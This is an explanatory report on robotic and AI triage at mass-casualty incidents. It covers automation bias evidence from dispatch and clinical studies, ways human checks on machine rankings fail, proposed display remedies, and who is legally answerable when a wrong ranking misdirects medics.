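A robot that loses its radio link keeps its reports and delivers them later, which suits a disaster. But the delay can be long, and medics may not notice it. Suppose a robot examines a woman at minute 4, rates her yellow and drives behind a collapsed wall. At minute 6, she starts struggling to breathe. The robot regains its link at minute 9, and a yellow marker appears on the medics' phones. The marker looks new, but the rating is five minutes old and already wrong. Hughes and colleagues give no figures for the delay, and the phone display they describe doesn't show the time of the examination or the software's confidence.

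A wrong entry can look as normal as a correct one. The team's engineers can see the state of every robot's sensors on a separate screen, but the team doesn't describe any sensor warning on the phones. When the first-year robots' radar failed, they reported normal-looking breathing rates that a medic would have had no reason to doubt. If the software merges two people lying close together into one marker, a green marker could keep medics away even if one of the two is bleeding.

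An image model writes a short description of each casualty and their surroundings to help medics find the person. The description could also help medics catch some mix-ups. If the description on the phone is of a man in a blue jacket and the medic finds a woman in a red one, the report probably belongs to someone else.

Many medics would probably look only at the triage colour and not read the accompanying report. In a German hospital exercise with 91 simulated casualties, described in *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals*, staff took an average of 59 seconds to triage a red casualty. Reading a report for 15 seconds would add about a quarter to that time.

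### Do responders follow wrong rankings?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave medics deliberately wrong rankings at a mass-casualty scene, so the evidence has to come from related tasks.

#### Ambulance dispatch

The closest evidence on how responders use machine rankings comes from a randomised trial with real patients. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in Sweden in which an ambulance became free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher pressed a button, and in about half of the situations the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. Dispatchers could choose a different patient after talking to the nurses who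 had taken the calls. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be the worst.

| How the first ambulance was assigned | Correct |
|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the tool | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with the tool | 68.3% |
| Always following the tool (calculated) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the tool marked 80.9% of the time. Without the marking, they chose the patient it would have marked in 54.0% of cases, so the marking changed roughly one decision in four.

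These dispatchers would have done better to trust the tool more. They overrode it in 19% of cases, and in those cases its choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than their own (3.9 / 0.191). Some overrides may have been justified by things vital signs don't capture, such as severe pain.

The overall benefit is uncertain. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that it can lose significance if they fill in the missing vital signs with a different random seed. The trial also left out the most urgent patients. Some dispatchers apparently repeated the comparison when the screen withheld the marking, which suggests they wanted the tool. Still, few comparable trials exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review from September 2026, counts one randomised trial among five studies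 of AI support for dispatch decisions.

#### Triage with drones and displays

*Comparison of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Technology-Assisted Triage versus Standard Practice* (Jain, Sibley and colleagues, 2018) tested drone video rather than a machine ranking, with 40 paramedic students at a simulated crash. Half the students started at a ground station, where they watched live video, told the pilots where to fly and used the drone's loudspeaker to send walking casualties away. They then went in and triaged the ten casualties by hand.

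By day, the drone group took a median of 8.86 minutes in total, compared with 5.24 for the other group. Both groups spent about five minutes at the scene, so nearly all the extra time went on watching the video. Both groups also saw the casualties in a similar order and tagged every one correctly, so the experiment can't show whether a drone improves triage. It also can't show how far students would trust a bad ranking, because they were given no wrong advice. The results do suggest that someone else should watch the video before the medics arrive.

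The SALT exercise by Hartman and colleagues provides even less evidence about rankings, despite "drone assistance" in its title. The drone delivered tourniquets and other supplies after 20 minutes, and there was no comparison group without it. Participants still gave drones a median of 9 out of 10 for usefulness, so high user ratings are poor evidence that a drone improves triage.

*Applications of Augmented Reality for Prehospital Emergency Care* reviews two trials in which responders received live guidance on a head-up display during mass-casualty triage. The guidance improved accuracy in one trial, but in the other it slowed triage without improving accuracy.

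#### Indirect evidence from other medical decisions

Several experiments deliberately included wrong advice, but none took place at a disaster. In the one closest to emergency care, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*) gave trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases and limited time to decide whether each patient needed blood or brain surgery. For half of the decisions, the screen added a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time. Even so, a summary of the patient's data plus a recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision by 80% compared with no aid, without slowing the clinicians down.

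In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared before the clinician had finished, and 34 of these ended in a wrong answer. These errors are weak evidence of severe automation bias, because in 26 of the 34 the clinician had already chosen the wrong answer, and only two switched from right to wrong.

Other groups were easier to mislead. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* tested members of the public with a symptom app, and *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested dermatologists. In the study described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 nurses used on-screen data to judge how likely patients were to need emergency care.

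| Study | Effect of right advice | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers | Overturned 2 of 31 right answers |
| *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* | Corrected 63 of 170 wrong answers | Overturned 8 of 29 right answers |
| *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance* | Accuracy rose by 3 points | Accuracy fell by 7 points |
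| Ohio State University | Performance improved by 50–60% | Performance fell by over 100% when the advice was most wrong |

If right advice raises accuracy by 3 points and wrong advice lowers it by 7, as with the dermatologists, the advice must be right more than 70% of the time to help overall (0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7). PRONTO's bleeding detector was right about half the time, so it would lower medics' accuracy by about two points if they reacted like the dermatologists. A medic beside the casualty can feel for blood, though, so the real effect could be smaller.

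### Why a human check can fail

Developers often present human approval as the safeguard against these errors. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, describe ATRACT as a "human-in-the-loop" system, but they haven't tested it with medics and leave integrating them to future work. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites reviews that found people rely too much on software mainly when the task is complex, their mental load is high and checking takes effort, all of which are true at a disaster.

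*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) cites some work in which hurried people relied more on automation and some in which they relied on it less. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on reading tissue samples, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it moved people's answers closer to the wrong advice.

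The order of events may explain part of the conflict. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with non-experts. When the machine's prediction came first, people with less time were worse at moving away from a wrong one. When people answered first, those with less time were less willing to change their answer to match the machine's. Time pressure seems to make people stick with whichever judgement came first, and on a casualty map the machine's colour comes first.

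#### No independent view

A remote operator who approves a robot's report usually sees only what the robot's camera saw. If a wound is on the casualty's back, neither the software nor the operator can detect it, so the operator's approval adds little. The operator also can't check a heart rate from a photograph. A medic at the casualty's side can check both, but only after the ranking has been used to choose whom the medic reaches first.

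Triage errors that rank a casualty too low are much harder to catch than those that rank one too high. If a casualty with only a sprained wrist is marked red, the first medic to arrive will correct the marker. A casualty marked green despite internal bleeding will wait longer for the visit that would reveal the mistake.

Checking a detector's alerts can't help an operator find people the detector missed. *AegisBench* describes how agencies use detectors so that one operator can cover ground that would take a search team days to walk. In the low-light tests, the detectors found nobody, so that operator would have received no true alerts to approve.

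#### One operator, several drones

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search in which one person supervises a fleet of drones and approves each suspected casualty. If the software's confidence is high, the drone stops and waits for the operator. If it is low, the drone scans further and sends an alert that expires after a set time. The drone then dismisses the detection and moves on unless the scan raises the confidence or the operator steps in.

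Suppose each drone raises a high-confidence alert every two minutes, and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge one. Three drones take up half the operator's time and six take up all of it. With more than six, drones would hover for longer and longer while waiting for the operator.

Low-confidence alerts would start to go unchecked well before that point, because the operator looks at them only when there is spare time. People who are half buried, covered in dust or lying under trees are likely to produce these alerts. A busy operator could miss many of the most badly injured people without rejecting any of their alerts.

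#### Too many false alarms

Search robots often need a low alarm threshold because the detector was not trained on data from the site. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports that this was true in DARPA's earlier underground robot contest, where an operator reviewed every reported object. If only one alert in 50 is real, an operator who rejects them all is right 98% of the time, and after an hour of rejecting false alerts, the operator can easily dismiss the real one.

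*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors on 4,400 forest images without people and found that detectors with similar accuracy can produce very different numbers of false alarms. For three of them, 63–79% of the false "people" overlapped with belongings, compared with about 6% for a fourth. A rucksack counts as a false alarm in a test but can be a valuable clue in a search, so operators need a way to mark an alert as "not a person, but worth a look".

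### What the aids improve

Working without aids isn't safe either. Without the tool, the Swedish dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the wrong patient in more than a third of cases. They also took a median of 202 seconds to send it, compared with 96 seconds with the tool, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The trauma clinicians without an aid got just over half of their decisions right.

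There is less evidence that aids reduce missed casualties. No published data support the claim that medics in the 2026 DARPA final found twice as many people with machines. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), people searched images for armed figures. A detector reduced their false alarms but did not significantly change the share of targets they missed without ever looking at them.

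The better argument for detectors is that they let teams search more ground. A drone that finds half the people in a valley is a clear gain if nobody would otherwise have searched it that day. The gain disappears if responders then treat the valley as cleared.

Staff in the German hospital exercise rated their workload at 66.7 out of 100 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Medics could complete the same questionnaire in exercises with and without a robot's ranking, but nobody seems to have made that comparison. Software can at least reduce the number of alerts. In the underground contest, one team's robots tracked each object over time and combined repeated sightings, so the operator received far fewer reports even with a low alarm threshold. That team tied for the top score and came second only because its last find was later than the winner's.

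### Comparing the remedies

Designers have proposed many ways to help people catch a machine's mistakes, and few of them have been through a relevant test:

| Remedy | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let people decide before they see the advice | Simulated trauma cases (indirect) | Wrong advice rarely overturned a right answer |
| Show the software's confidence | Ambulance dispatch | No clear change in how often people followed it |
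| Show the data behind the advice | Remote patient monitoring (indirect) | Little effect |
| Show the source image | None found | – |
| Mark inferred fields | None found | – |
| Take a second look before lowering a category | None found | – |
| Allow overrides and log them | Ambulance dispatch | Overrides lowered accuracy, and the records revealed it |

Deciding before seeing the machine's advice has the best support, though the evidence is still thin. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study in which wrong AI predictions sharply reduced people's accuracy at matching faces, cites early evidence for this approach. It doesn't fully protect against wrong advice, which still cost the dermatologists 7 points even though they answered first. It can also make people reject good advice, and advice that comes late may go unread. In a third of the decisions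 that came with a recommendation, the trauma clinicians had already moved on before it appeared. A medic could use this approach by quickly examining a casualty before opening the robot's report. It can't help the medic choose whom to visit first, because the medic then has only the map to go on.

The Swedish result suggests that showing a tool's confidence may not help dispatchers judge when to follow it. The tool's mark was red for high confidence and orange for low. Its choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence cases, yet dispatchers followed it almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Red and orange both look like warnings, so a plainer signal might work better. On a casualty map, a hollow marker labelled "not examined" would be harder to misread than a slightly different colour.

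Explanations did no better in the Ohio State study, where the screen could highlight data relevant to the patient's condition. Participants mostly followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the data contradicted it. Responders may similarly follow a priority colour on a map even when the underlying report contradicts it.

The source image could be more useful than an explanation, because a medic can spot a red jacket that the software mistook for blood. The image should be large and show when the robot took it. Labeling inferred fields takes almost no effort, so developers needn't wait for a trial. The image and labels help only if medics open the report, so the marker itself should show the age of the ranking and whether any urgent sign is missing.

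A second look before a robot lowers a casualty's category is meant to catch the error that medics are most likely to miss. Suppose robots propose moving 12 of 30 casualties to a lower category, and two of those changes are wrong. If another robot, or the same one from a different side, needs 40 seconds to check each casualty, checking all 12 takes eight minutes. Raising a category doesn't need this delay, because the first medic to arrive will correct a mistake. The second look should use a different sensor or angle where possible.

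Medics must be able to override a machine ranking quickly, and the correction should reach every phone. A robot's later report shouldn't silently replace a medic's finding, although it could alert the medic to a change. The phone display that Hughes and colleagues describe doesn't let medics correct an entry.

A log of overrides can show whether the people or the software were right more often. Spangler and colleagues could work out how much the Swedish overrides worsened decisions only because they had recorded both the tool's choice and the dispatcher's. But a log can discourage people from using their judgement. Some of the trauma clinicians feared legal consequences if they ignored a recommendation, and one surgical trainee told Mastrianni and colleagues, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Recording agreements as well as overrides would help, because the log would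 then show when a medic followed a wrong ranking as well as when one rejected a right one.

Organisers could test all these remedies in an ordinary exercise with role-players. They would plant a few wrong and outdated markers on the medics' phones, vary the display between teams, count how many errors each team caught, and measure how long the affected casualties waited.

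## Who is answerable when a ranking misdirects responders

Suppose a bomb has exploded in a market. Six minutes later, a robot stops beside a man who is taking 34 breaths a minute because air trapped in his chest is pressing on his lungs. The robot measures his rate as 18. At his true rate, START would class him as immediate (red), but the software marks him as delayed (yellow), so the nearest medic follows her map to a red marker instead. He is dead when she gets to him 25 minutes later, although releasing the air would have taken her only a minute or two.

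No documented rescue has used a machine's ranking of casualties, and no court or public inquiry appears to have dealt with a ranking that misdirected responders. Lawyers would have to work out who is answerable from the rules on ambulances, emergency calls, medical devices and defective products. The closest real cases concern emergency calls and dispatch software, and they are only analogies.

### Who could have prevented the error

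| | What they controlled | What would put them at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sensors, software, tests and manual | Never testing on people who breathe fast, or hiding poor results |
| Purchasing agency | Choice of robot, training, rules for its use | Buying it without asking for error rates |
| Incident commander | How medics used the map | Ordering medics to ignore yellow markers indefinitely |
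| Operator | Where the robot went next | Ignoring a sensor warning |
| Medic | Whom to examine | Walking past a man who was visibly fighting for air |

Which of them is most at fault depends on why the robot read 18. If a filter removed every rhythm faster than 30 breaths a minute, the sensor could never have worked for the people START's breathing check is meant to find. The developer could easily have discovered this by testing the sensor on volunteers who had just sprinted, since they can breathe that fast. If a sensor instead misreads 30% of people breathing that fast, testing it on ten of them will reveal at least one error 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

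If the developer ran that test and printed the result in the manual, responsibility shifts toward the agency. Someone there should have read the manual and either trained crews to recheck yellow casualties or bought a different robot.

The commander had good reason to send medics to red markers first, because the colours are meant to set the order of treatment. An order to leave yellow casualties until every red one had been treated would be harder to defend if the commander knew that an unproven machine had assigned the colours. The operator could act only on what the screen showed, and would be at fault for leaving a weak-signal warning unread for ten minutes but not for accepting a normal-looking reading of 18. The medic is the least answerable, unless she passed close enough to see how the man was breathing.

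### Proving that the delay killed him

The bomb, not the robot, injured the man, so his family would have to show that he would probably have lived if the reading had been right.

Suppose that 80% of people with his injuries survive with prompt treatment and 30% survive if treatment comes 25 minutes late. Of 100 such people treated late, 70 die, and prompt treatment would have saved 50 of those 70. The chance that the delay caused his death is therefore 71%, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

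Suppose a casualty has a 40% chance of survival if treated promptly and a 10% chance if treated late. Of 100 such people who wait, 90 die, and prompt treatment would have saved 30 of them. If he dies after a delay, the probability that the delay caused his death is 33%. The claim therefore fails under the usual rule, which requires more than 50%, although the delay cut his chance of survival by three-quarters. French courts and those of some US states can award compensation for the lost chance itself. English courts generally refuse to do so in medical cases.

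The family would also need to show that the medic would have reached him in time if his marker had been red. If six other people nearby had red markers, she might have gone to them first anyway.

### United States

#### Negligence and immunity

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused. Courts would compare the medic with a reasonable medic in the same emergency, so she could usually defend herself by showing that she followed the map as her service had trained her to. The agency is a more obvious defendant, but it has several kinds of protection.

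In many states, emergency services owe their duty to the public as a whole, so an individual can sue only if they had a special relationship with the service. New York's highest court found such a relationship in *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983). A woman called 911 about a burglar, and the call-taker promised help but recorded the wrong address. The intruder killed her. The court upheld an award of $800,000, partly because she had relied on the promise.

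The man in the market never spoke to a person, but robots such as PRONTO's talk to casualties through a loudspeaker. If a recorded message had told him to lie still because a medic was coming, and he had stopped crawling towards the ambulances, his family would have a much stronger argument. Designers should therefore be careful about the promises they put in these messages.

A Texas case comes closer to a triage error. In *City of Dallas v. Sanchez* (2016), two 911 calls about drug overdoses came from the same apartment complex within ten minutes. Responders concluded that both calls were about one person and left without checking on Matthew Sanchez, who died. His parents blamed a fault in the phone system that had cut off his call. Texas law lets people sue a city over a death caused by its equipment, but the state's supreme court held that the dropped call was too remote a cause, given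 the responders' later mistake. Although people rather than software merged the two casualties, a city could use the same reasoning to argue that a medic's decision, not the robot, caused the death in the market.

Federal rescuers have a different protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over the negligence of government employees, but not over choices that involve policy judgement. In *Johnson v. United States* (1991), an appeals court applied this exception to park rangers' decisions about when and how to search for a missing climber. The exception would probably also cover choosing which robot to buy, but it might not cover failing to install a required software update, because the requirement leaves no room for judgement.

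Good Samaritan statutes would help few of the people involved. They cover people who voluntarily give emergency help in good faith, usually unless they are grossly negligent. A passer-by who treated someone the map had marked red would normally be covered. A paid medic on duty usually would not, though many states have separate laws that shield ambulance crews from claims of ordinary negligence. Neither kind of law was written for companies that sell robots.

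#### Product liability

Because the agency and medic are largely protected, the developer may be the only party the family can realistically sue. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software on its own is a product. A robot with built-in software is clearly a product, so the dispute matters more for a phone app or a program that runs on someone else's drone.

The family could argue that the design was defective, which in many states means showing that a reasonable alternative existed. This would be easy for a filter that stops at 30 breaths a minute, because Team Chiron's software searched for rates up to 60. The family could also argue that the manual lacked a warning about fast breathing. The developer would probably reply that the robot was only an aid and that the medic made the decision. That defense would be weak if the developer had advertised the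 robot as a way to decide whom to reach first.

#### The FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or help treat people. Congress exempted some decision aids in 2016, but only if they meet four conditions:

- The software doesn't analyse a medical image or a signal from a sensor.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
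- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The robot in the market fails the first condition because it calculates a breathing rate from a sensor signal. The FDA relaxed its guidance on decision aids in January 2026, but guidance can't remove a condition Congress wrote into the statute. If a medic types the breathing rate into an app instead, the app is more likely to be exempt, although a medic with 30 casualties has little time to review anything. A drone that only finds people, without assessing their health, probably isn't a medical device.

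The FDA already regulates software that changes the order in which patients get attention. In 2018, it authorised a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and alerts a specialist, and it created a device category for such tools. The stroke program is analogous to a triage robot but is an easier case, because the specialist can look at the same scan and the usual queue continues if the program misses something.

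FDA clearance would not necessarily protect the developer from a lawsuit, because it generally does not block state-law claims. Full premarket approval, which is less common and which the FDA requires for the riskiest devices, blocks many of them.

### European Union

European rules are changing quickly, and most of those that matter here don't apply yet:

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
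|---|---|
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, triage software that is not a medical device | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, triage software that is a medical device needing outside assessment | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
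| AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains all three AI Act dates. It postponed the two start dates because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and kept the 2030 deadline from the original Act. Other systems in use before the new rules start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

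#### The AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that prioritises emergency dispatch and software for emergency patient triage. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* notes that high-risk systems are legal but must meet extra requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would count search and rescue organisations as emergency services. The draft would also treat software that flags life-threatening calls as high-risk even when a human call-taker makes the final decision, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules just by keeping a medic in charge.

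The draft does exempt some tools that only report facts. One example in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a display for an on-site commander, closely resembles the systems in the DARPA Triage Challenge. It combines data from rescue robots, drones and people to show where casualties are and, for instance, their body temperature. The Commission considers this a narrow preparatory task as long as the display doesn't evaluate the information for triage.

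The exemption would treat the same mistake differently depending on what the robot displays. The robot in the market would be high-risk if it showed a yellow marker but might be exempt if it showed only "18 breaths a minute", even though a medic applying START to that rate would reach the same wrong category. A displayed breathing rate is an estimate, so the Commission should limit the exemption to measurements with a known and acceptable error. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were open for comment until 23 July 2026.

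Triage software that measures breathing to judge a person's condition is probably also a medical device, so the later start date of August 2028 would apply. Simpler software that ranks people without a clinical assessment would have to comply eight months earlier, even though it may be less dangerous.

Once the duties apply, developers of a high-risk system must state how accurate it is, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it record events automatically. Users must assign trained people to supervise it, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Developers must report serious incidents, within ten days if someone has died, though for medical devices most of these reports are made under the existing device rules. Breaking the Act's rules can lead to fines, but the money doesn't go to the casualty's family.

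#### Compensation

The new Product Liability Directive is more useful to the family. It makes manufacturers liable for death or injury caused by a defective product, without proof of negligence. It expressly counts software as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

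In the market case, a mistake by someone else, such as the medic, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the family. An agency that substantially modifies a robot, perhaps by retraining its software on local data, can also become liable as a manufacturer. Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence would fail here if a test on ten out-of-breath volunteers could have revealed the defect.

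The directive doesn't cover mistakes by the agency, commander or medic. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people suing over such mistakes to get evidence about high-risk systems and to link a person's fault to the software's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against users of triage software therefore depend on each country's rules about negligence and public bodies.

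### Military use

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. If a company sells the same robot to a fire service, the Act covers the civilian version. On the battlefield, the main rules come from the Geneva Conventions.

The First Geneva Convention forbids adverse distinction between the wounded, for example by nationality, and requires each side to take all possible measures to find and collect them. What is possible depends partly on the danger to rescuers. *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* argues that drones change this calculation, because an army that once had to weigh a wounded enemy against the lives of four medics may now have to weigh him against $35,000 of equipment and a small security risk. This comparison leaves out other wounded soldiers who need the same robot, and robots are scarce in Ukraine. But if a robot is available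 and the route is passable, danger to rescuers becomes a much weaker excuse for leaving an enemy behind.

Accidentally misreading a casualty's breathing is not adverse distinction, whichever side the casualty is on. But a system can favour one side without anyone intending it. ATRACT, the British battlefield system, gets vital signs from wearable sensors, which an army gives only to its own soldiers. If the software ranked people with readings above people without them, it would systematically put wounded enemies last. A commander who knew this and kept using the ranking would struggle to claim that only medical reasons determined the order.

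Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that their troops were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine therefore doesn't apply when a subordinate follows a wrong yellow marker in good faith, because that isn't a crime. A commander who sent an untested robot into use could still be disciplined for neglecting a duty, even if no one committed a war crime.

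Lewis argues in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* that international law assumes its rules apply to human agents, so armies should use AI in war only in ways that people can understand, assess and attribute to someone. The UN General Assembly took a similar position in December 2024, when Resolution 79/239 affirmed that humanitarian law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Khachatryan, who describes the resolution in a policy essay, notes that resolutions don't restrain machines by themselves.

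Injured soldiers have few ways to sue. Under the US Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States*, service members can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. The Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. A manufacturer can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about (*Boyle v. United Technologies*, 1988). The disclosure requirement gives companies a strong reason to report bad test results to the army.

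British soldiers have slightly more scope to sue. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed claims about poorly protected vehicles and missing equipment to proceed, because immunity for combat decisions didn't automatically cover choices about equipment and training made far from the fighting. By analogy, if a robot misranked a soldier, the soldier's family might be able to challenge the decision to buy the robot, but not the medic's choice under fire.

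Military developers also have voluntary safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues write that ATRACT follows the UK Ministry of Defence's five principles for AI, one of which is responsibility, and that the system should support decisions in an auditable way. They don't describe the records that an auditor would use. According to minutes published by MOD (2024), the team told the ministry's ethics panel that it would fill in an ethics checklist regularly. In *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, Lee, Kenning and colleagues adopt the view that obeying the law isn't enough to make an AI system ethically justifiable. A checklist can make engineers think about a wrong ranking before it happens, but it doesn't give the casualty's family a right to an explanation or compensation.

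### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour. A learning machine forms its own rules from data, so its makers can't predict what it will do in each situation, and its users can't step in before every mistake. Nor can the machine be meaningfully blamed or punished. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that the programmer, the commander and the machine can't fairly be blamed.

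The argument that nobody is answerable does not apply to many triage errors. If a filter stops at 30 breaths a minute, an engineer set that limit as an ordinary design decision. The argument would be more plausible if a neural network had learned to give everyone an average breathing rate, since nobody chose that behaviour.

A strong reply is that people can be responsible for a mistake without having predicted it. Developers may be unable to say what a network will output for a particular casualty, but they can measure how often it is wrong about people who breathe fast, and they can decide not to sell it. An agency can ask for that error rate before it buys the robot. People who release or rely on a machine they know is unpredictable are responsible for taking that risk, just as a driver who closes their eyes is responsible for a crash they couldn't foresee in detail.

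Defenders of the gap can point to a harder version of the case. Suppose the developer tested the robot properly, told everyone that it misses 2% of immediate casualties, and showed that medics miss 10% without it. The agency trained its crews, and everyone followed the rules. The man in the market was one of the 2%. Nobody seems to have done anything wrong, yet he died because of a machine's error.

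But having no one to blame may not be a problem. When a good blood test misses a disease, people don't usually assume someone was at fault. The victim's family should still get an explanation, and probably compensation from a fund or insurer that pays regardless of blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish between having someone to blame and having someone who can explain what happened. The lack of an explanation seems the more serious danger in robotic triage, because most of the systems described so far don't show medics how they reached a category.

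A different problem is that each person may have made only a small mistake. Perhaps the developer tested the system on too few people, the agency didn't ask about the testing, and the commander assumed that the agency had, so each relied on someone else to catch the error. Organisations had this problem before they used robots, and they can reduce it by deciding in advance who must approve the error rate, who must train the medics and who can switch the system off.

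### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over it. This can protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

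The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 is a common analogy. The car's software failed to identify a woman crossing the road as a pedestrian in time, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but the case shows how differently the law can treat the person at the controls and the organisation that designed the job.

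The medic in the market is even more exposed in some ways. She was the last person who could have saved the man, her name is in the incident record, and the manual probably gives medics the final decision. Yet she could not have known that the reading was wrong. Trauma clinicians already worry about being blamed for ignoring software, so a service that also punished them for following it would leave them no safe choice.

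An inquiry could test whether blaming her is fair by showing the same map to 20 medics with similar training. If 19 of them also go to the red marker, replacing her would not have saved the man, and the fault is probably in the display, the rules or the robot. If most of them stop to check on him, her decision needs a closer look. The medics mustn't know how the case ended, because people who know about a death tend to see warnings that weren't obvious at the time.

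### What an inquiry would need

Two inquiries into emergency software show how much records matter. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service introduced a computer system that chose which ambulance to send to each call. The system depended on accurate information about each ambulance's location and availability. When this information was wrong, it sent two ambulances to some calls and distant ones to others. Error messages piled up faster than staff could deal with them. About a week later, the system stopped working altogether because a programmer had left in code that slowly used up the server's memory.

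The public inquiry reported in 1993 that neither the system nor its users had been ready. It criticised how managers had chosen the supplier, the rushed timetable, and the lack of testing and training. It could reach these conclusions because it had the contracts, test plans and minutes as well as the computer's records. With only the control room's records, the investigators might well have concluded that the operators were too slow.

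The other case is a 911 outage in the United States in April 2014. A counter in Intrado's call-routing software reached a preset limit, and more than 6,600 calls across seven states failed to get through. The Federal Communications Commission investigated and found that the system had not raised an adequate alarm. CenturyLink, a phone company, agreed to pay $16 million, and Intrado agreed to pay $1.4 million. American phone companies must report major outages to the commission, but no equivalent body investigates rankings made by rescue robots.

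For the market bombing, investigators would need at least the following:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor recording | Whether the man's true breathing rate was visible in the signal |
| Software version and settings | Whether a filter or a default value produced the 18 |
| Signal quality and failed readings | Whether the robot had reason to report "unknown" |
| Times of measurement, sending and display | How old the ranking was when the medic saw it |
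| Copy of the medic's screen | What she could have known |
| Positions of medics and casualties | Whether anyone could have reached him in time |
| Overrides and orders | Whether people changed or questioned the ranking |
| Test results by breathing rate | Whether the developer knew about the problem |
| Purchase and training records | What the agency asked for and taught |
| Earlier incident reports | Whether the same error had happened before |

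The raw recording is the most important item and perhaps the easiest to lose. The example assumes that the man was breathing 34 times a minute, but in a real incident nobody would know that. The robot's log would contain only its reading of 18, and the medic couldn't check it because the man had stopped breathing by the time the medic arrived. Without the recording, investigators couldn't tell whether the sensor was wrong or the man got worse after a correct reading.

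Keeping the recordings would take little storage. If the sensors and cameras produce 20 megabits a second and the robot records each of 30 casualties for 15 seconds, the total is about 1.1 GB, which fits on a phone. The robot should copy at least the recordings of yellow, green and black casualties to another machine, in case a building collapses on the robot. The recordings show badly injured people who never agreed to be filmed, so the agency also needs to limit who can watch them and how long it keeps them.

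The records must also be hard to alter. In *Kent v Griffiths*, an English case about an ambulance that took about 40 minutes to reach a woman with asthma, the trial judge found that a crew member had falsified the arrival time. Software makes such changes easier to hide, so each entry should have a secure timestamp, and someone other than the developer or the agency should keep a copy.

Incident reports should cover near misses as well as deaths. If robots wrongly mark ten of 500 casualties as yellow over several incidents, perhaps only one of those errors leads to a death, which could look like bad luck. If medics report all ten, someone may notice that eight of the casualties were breathing fast.

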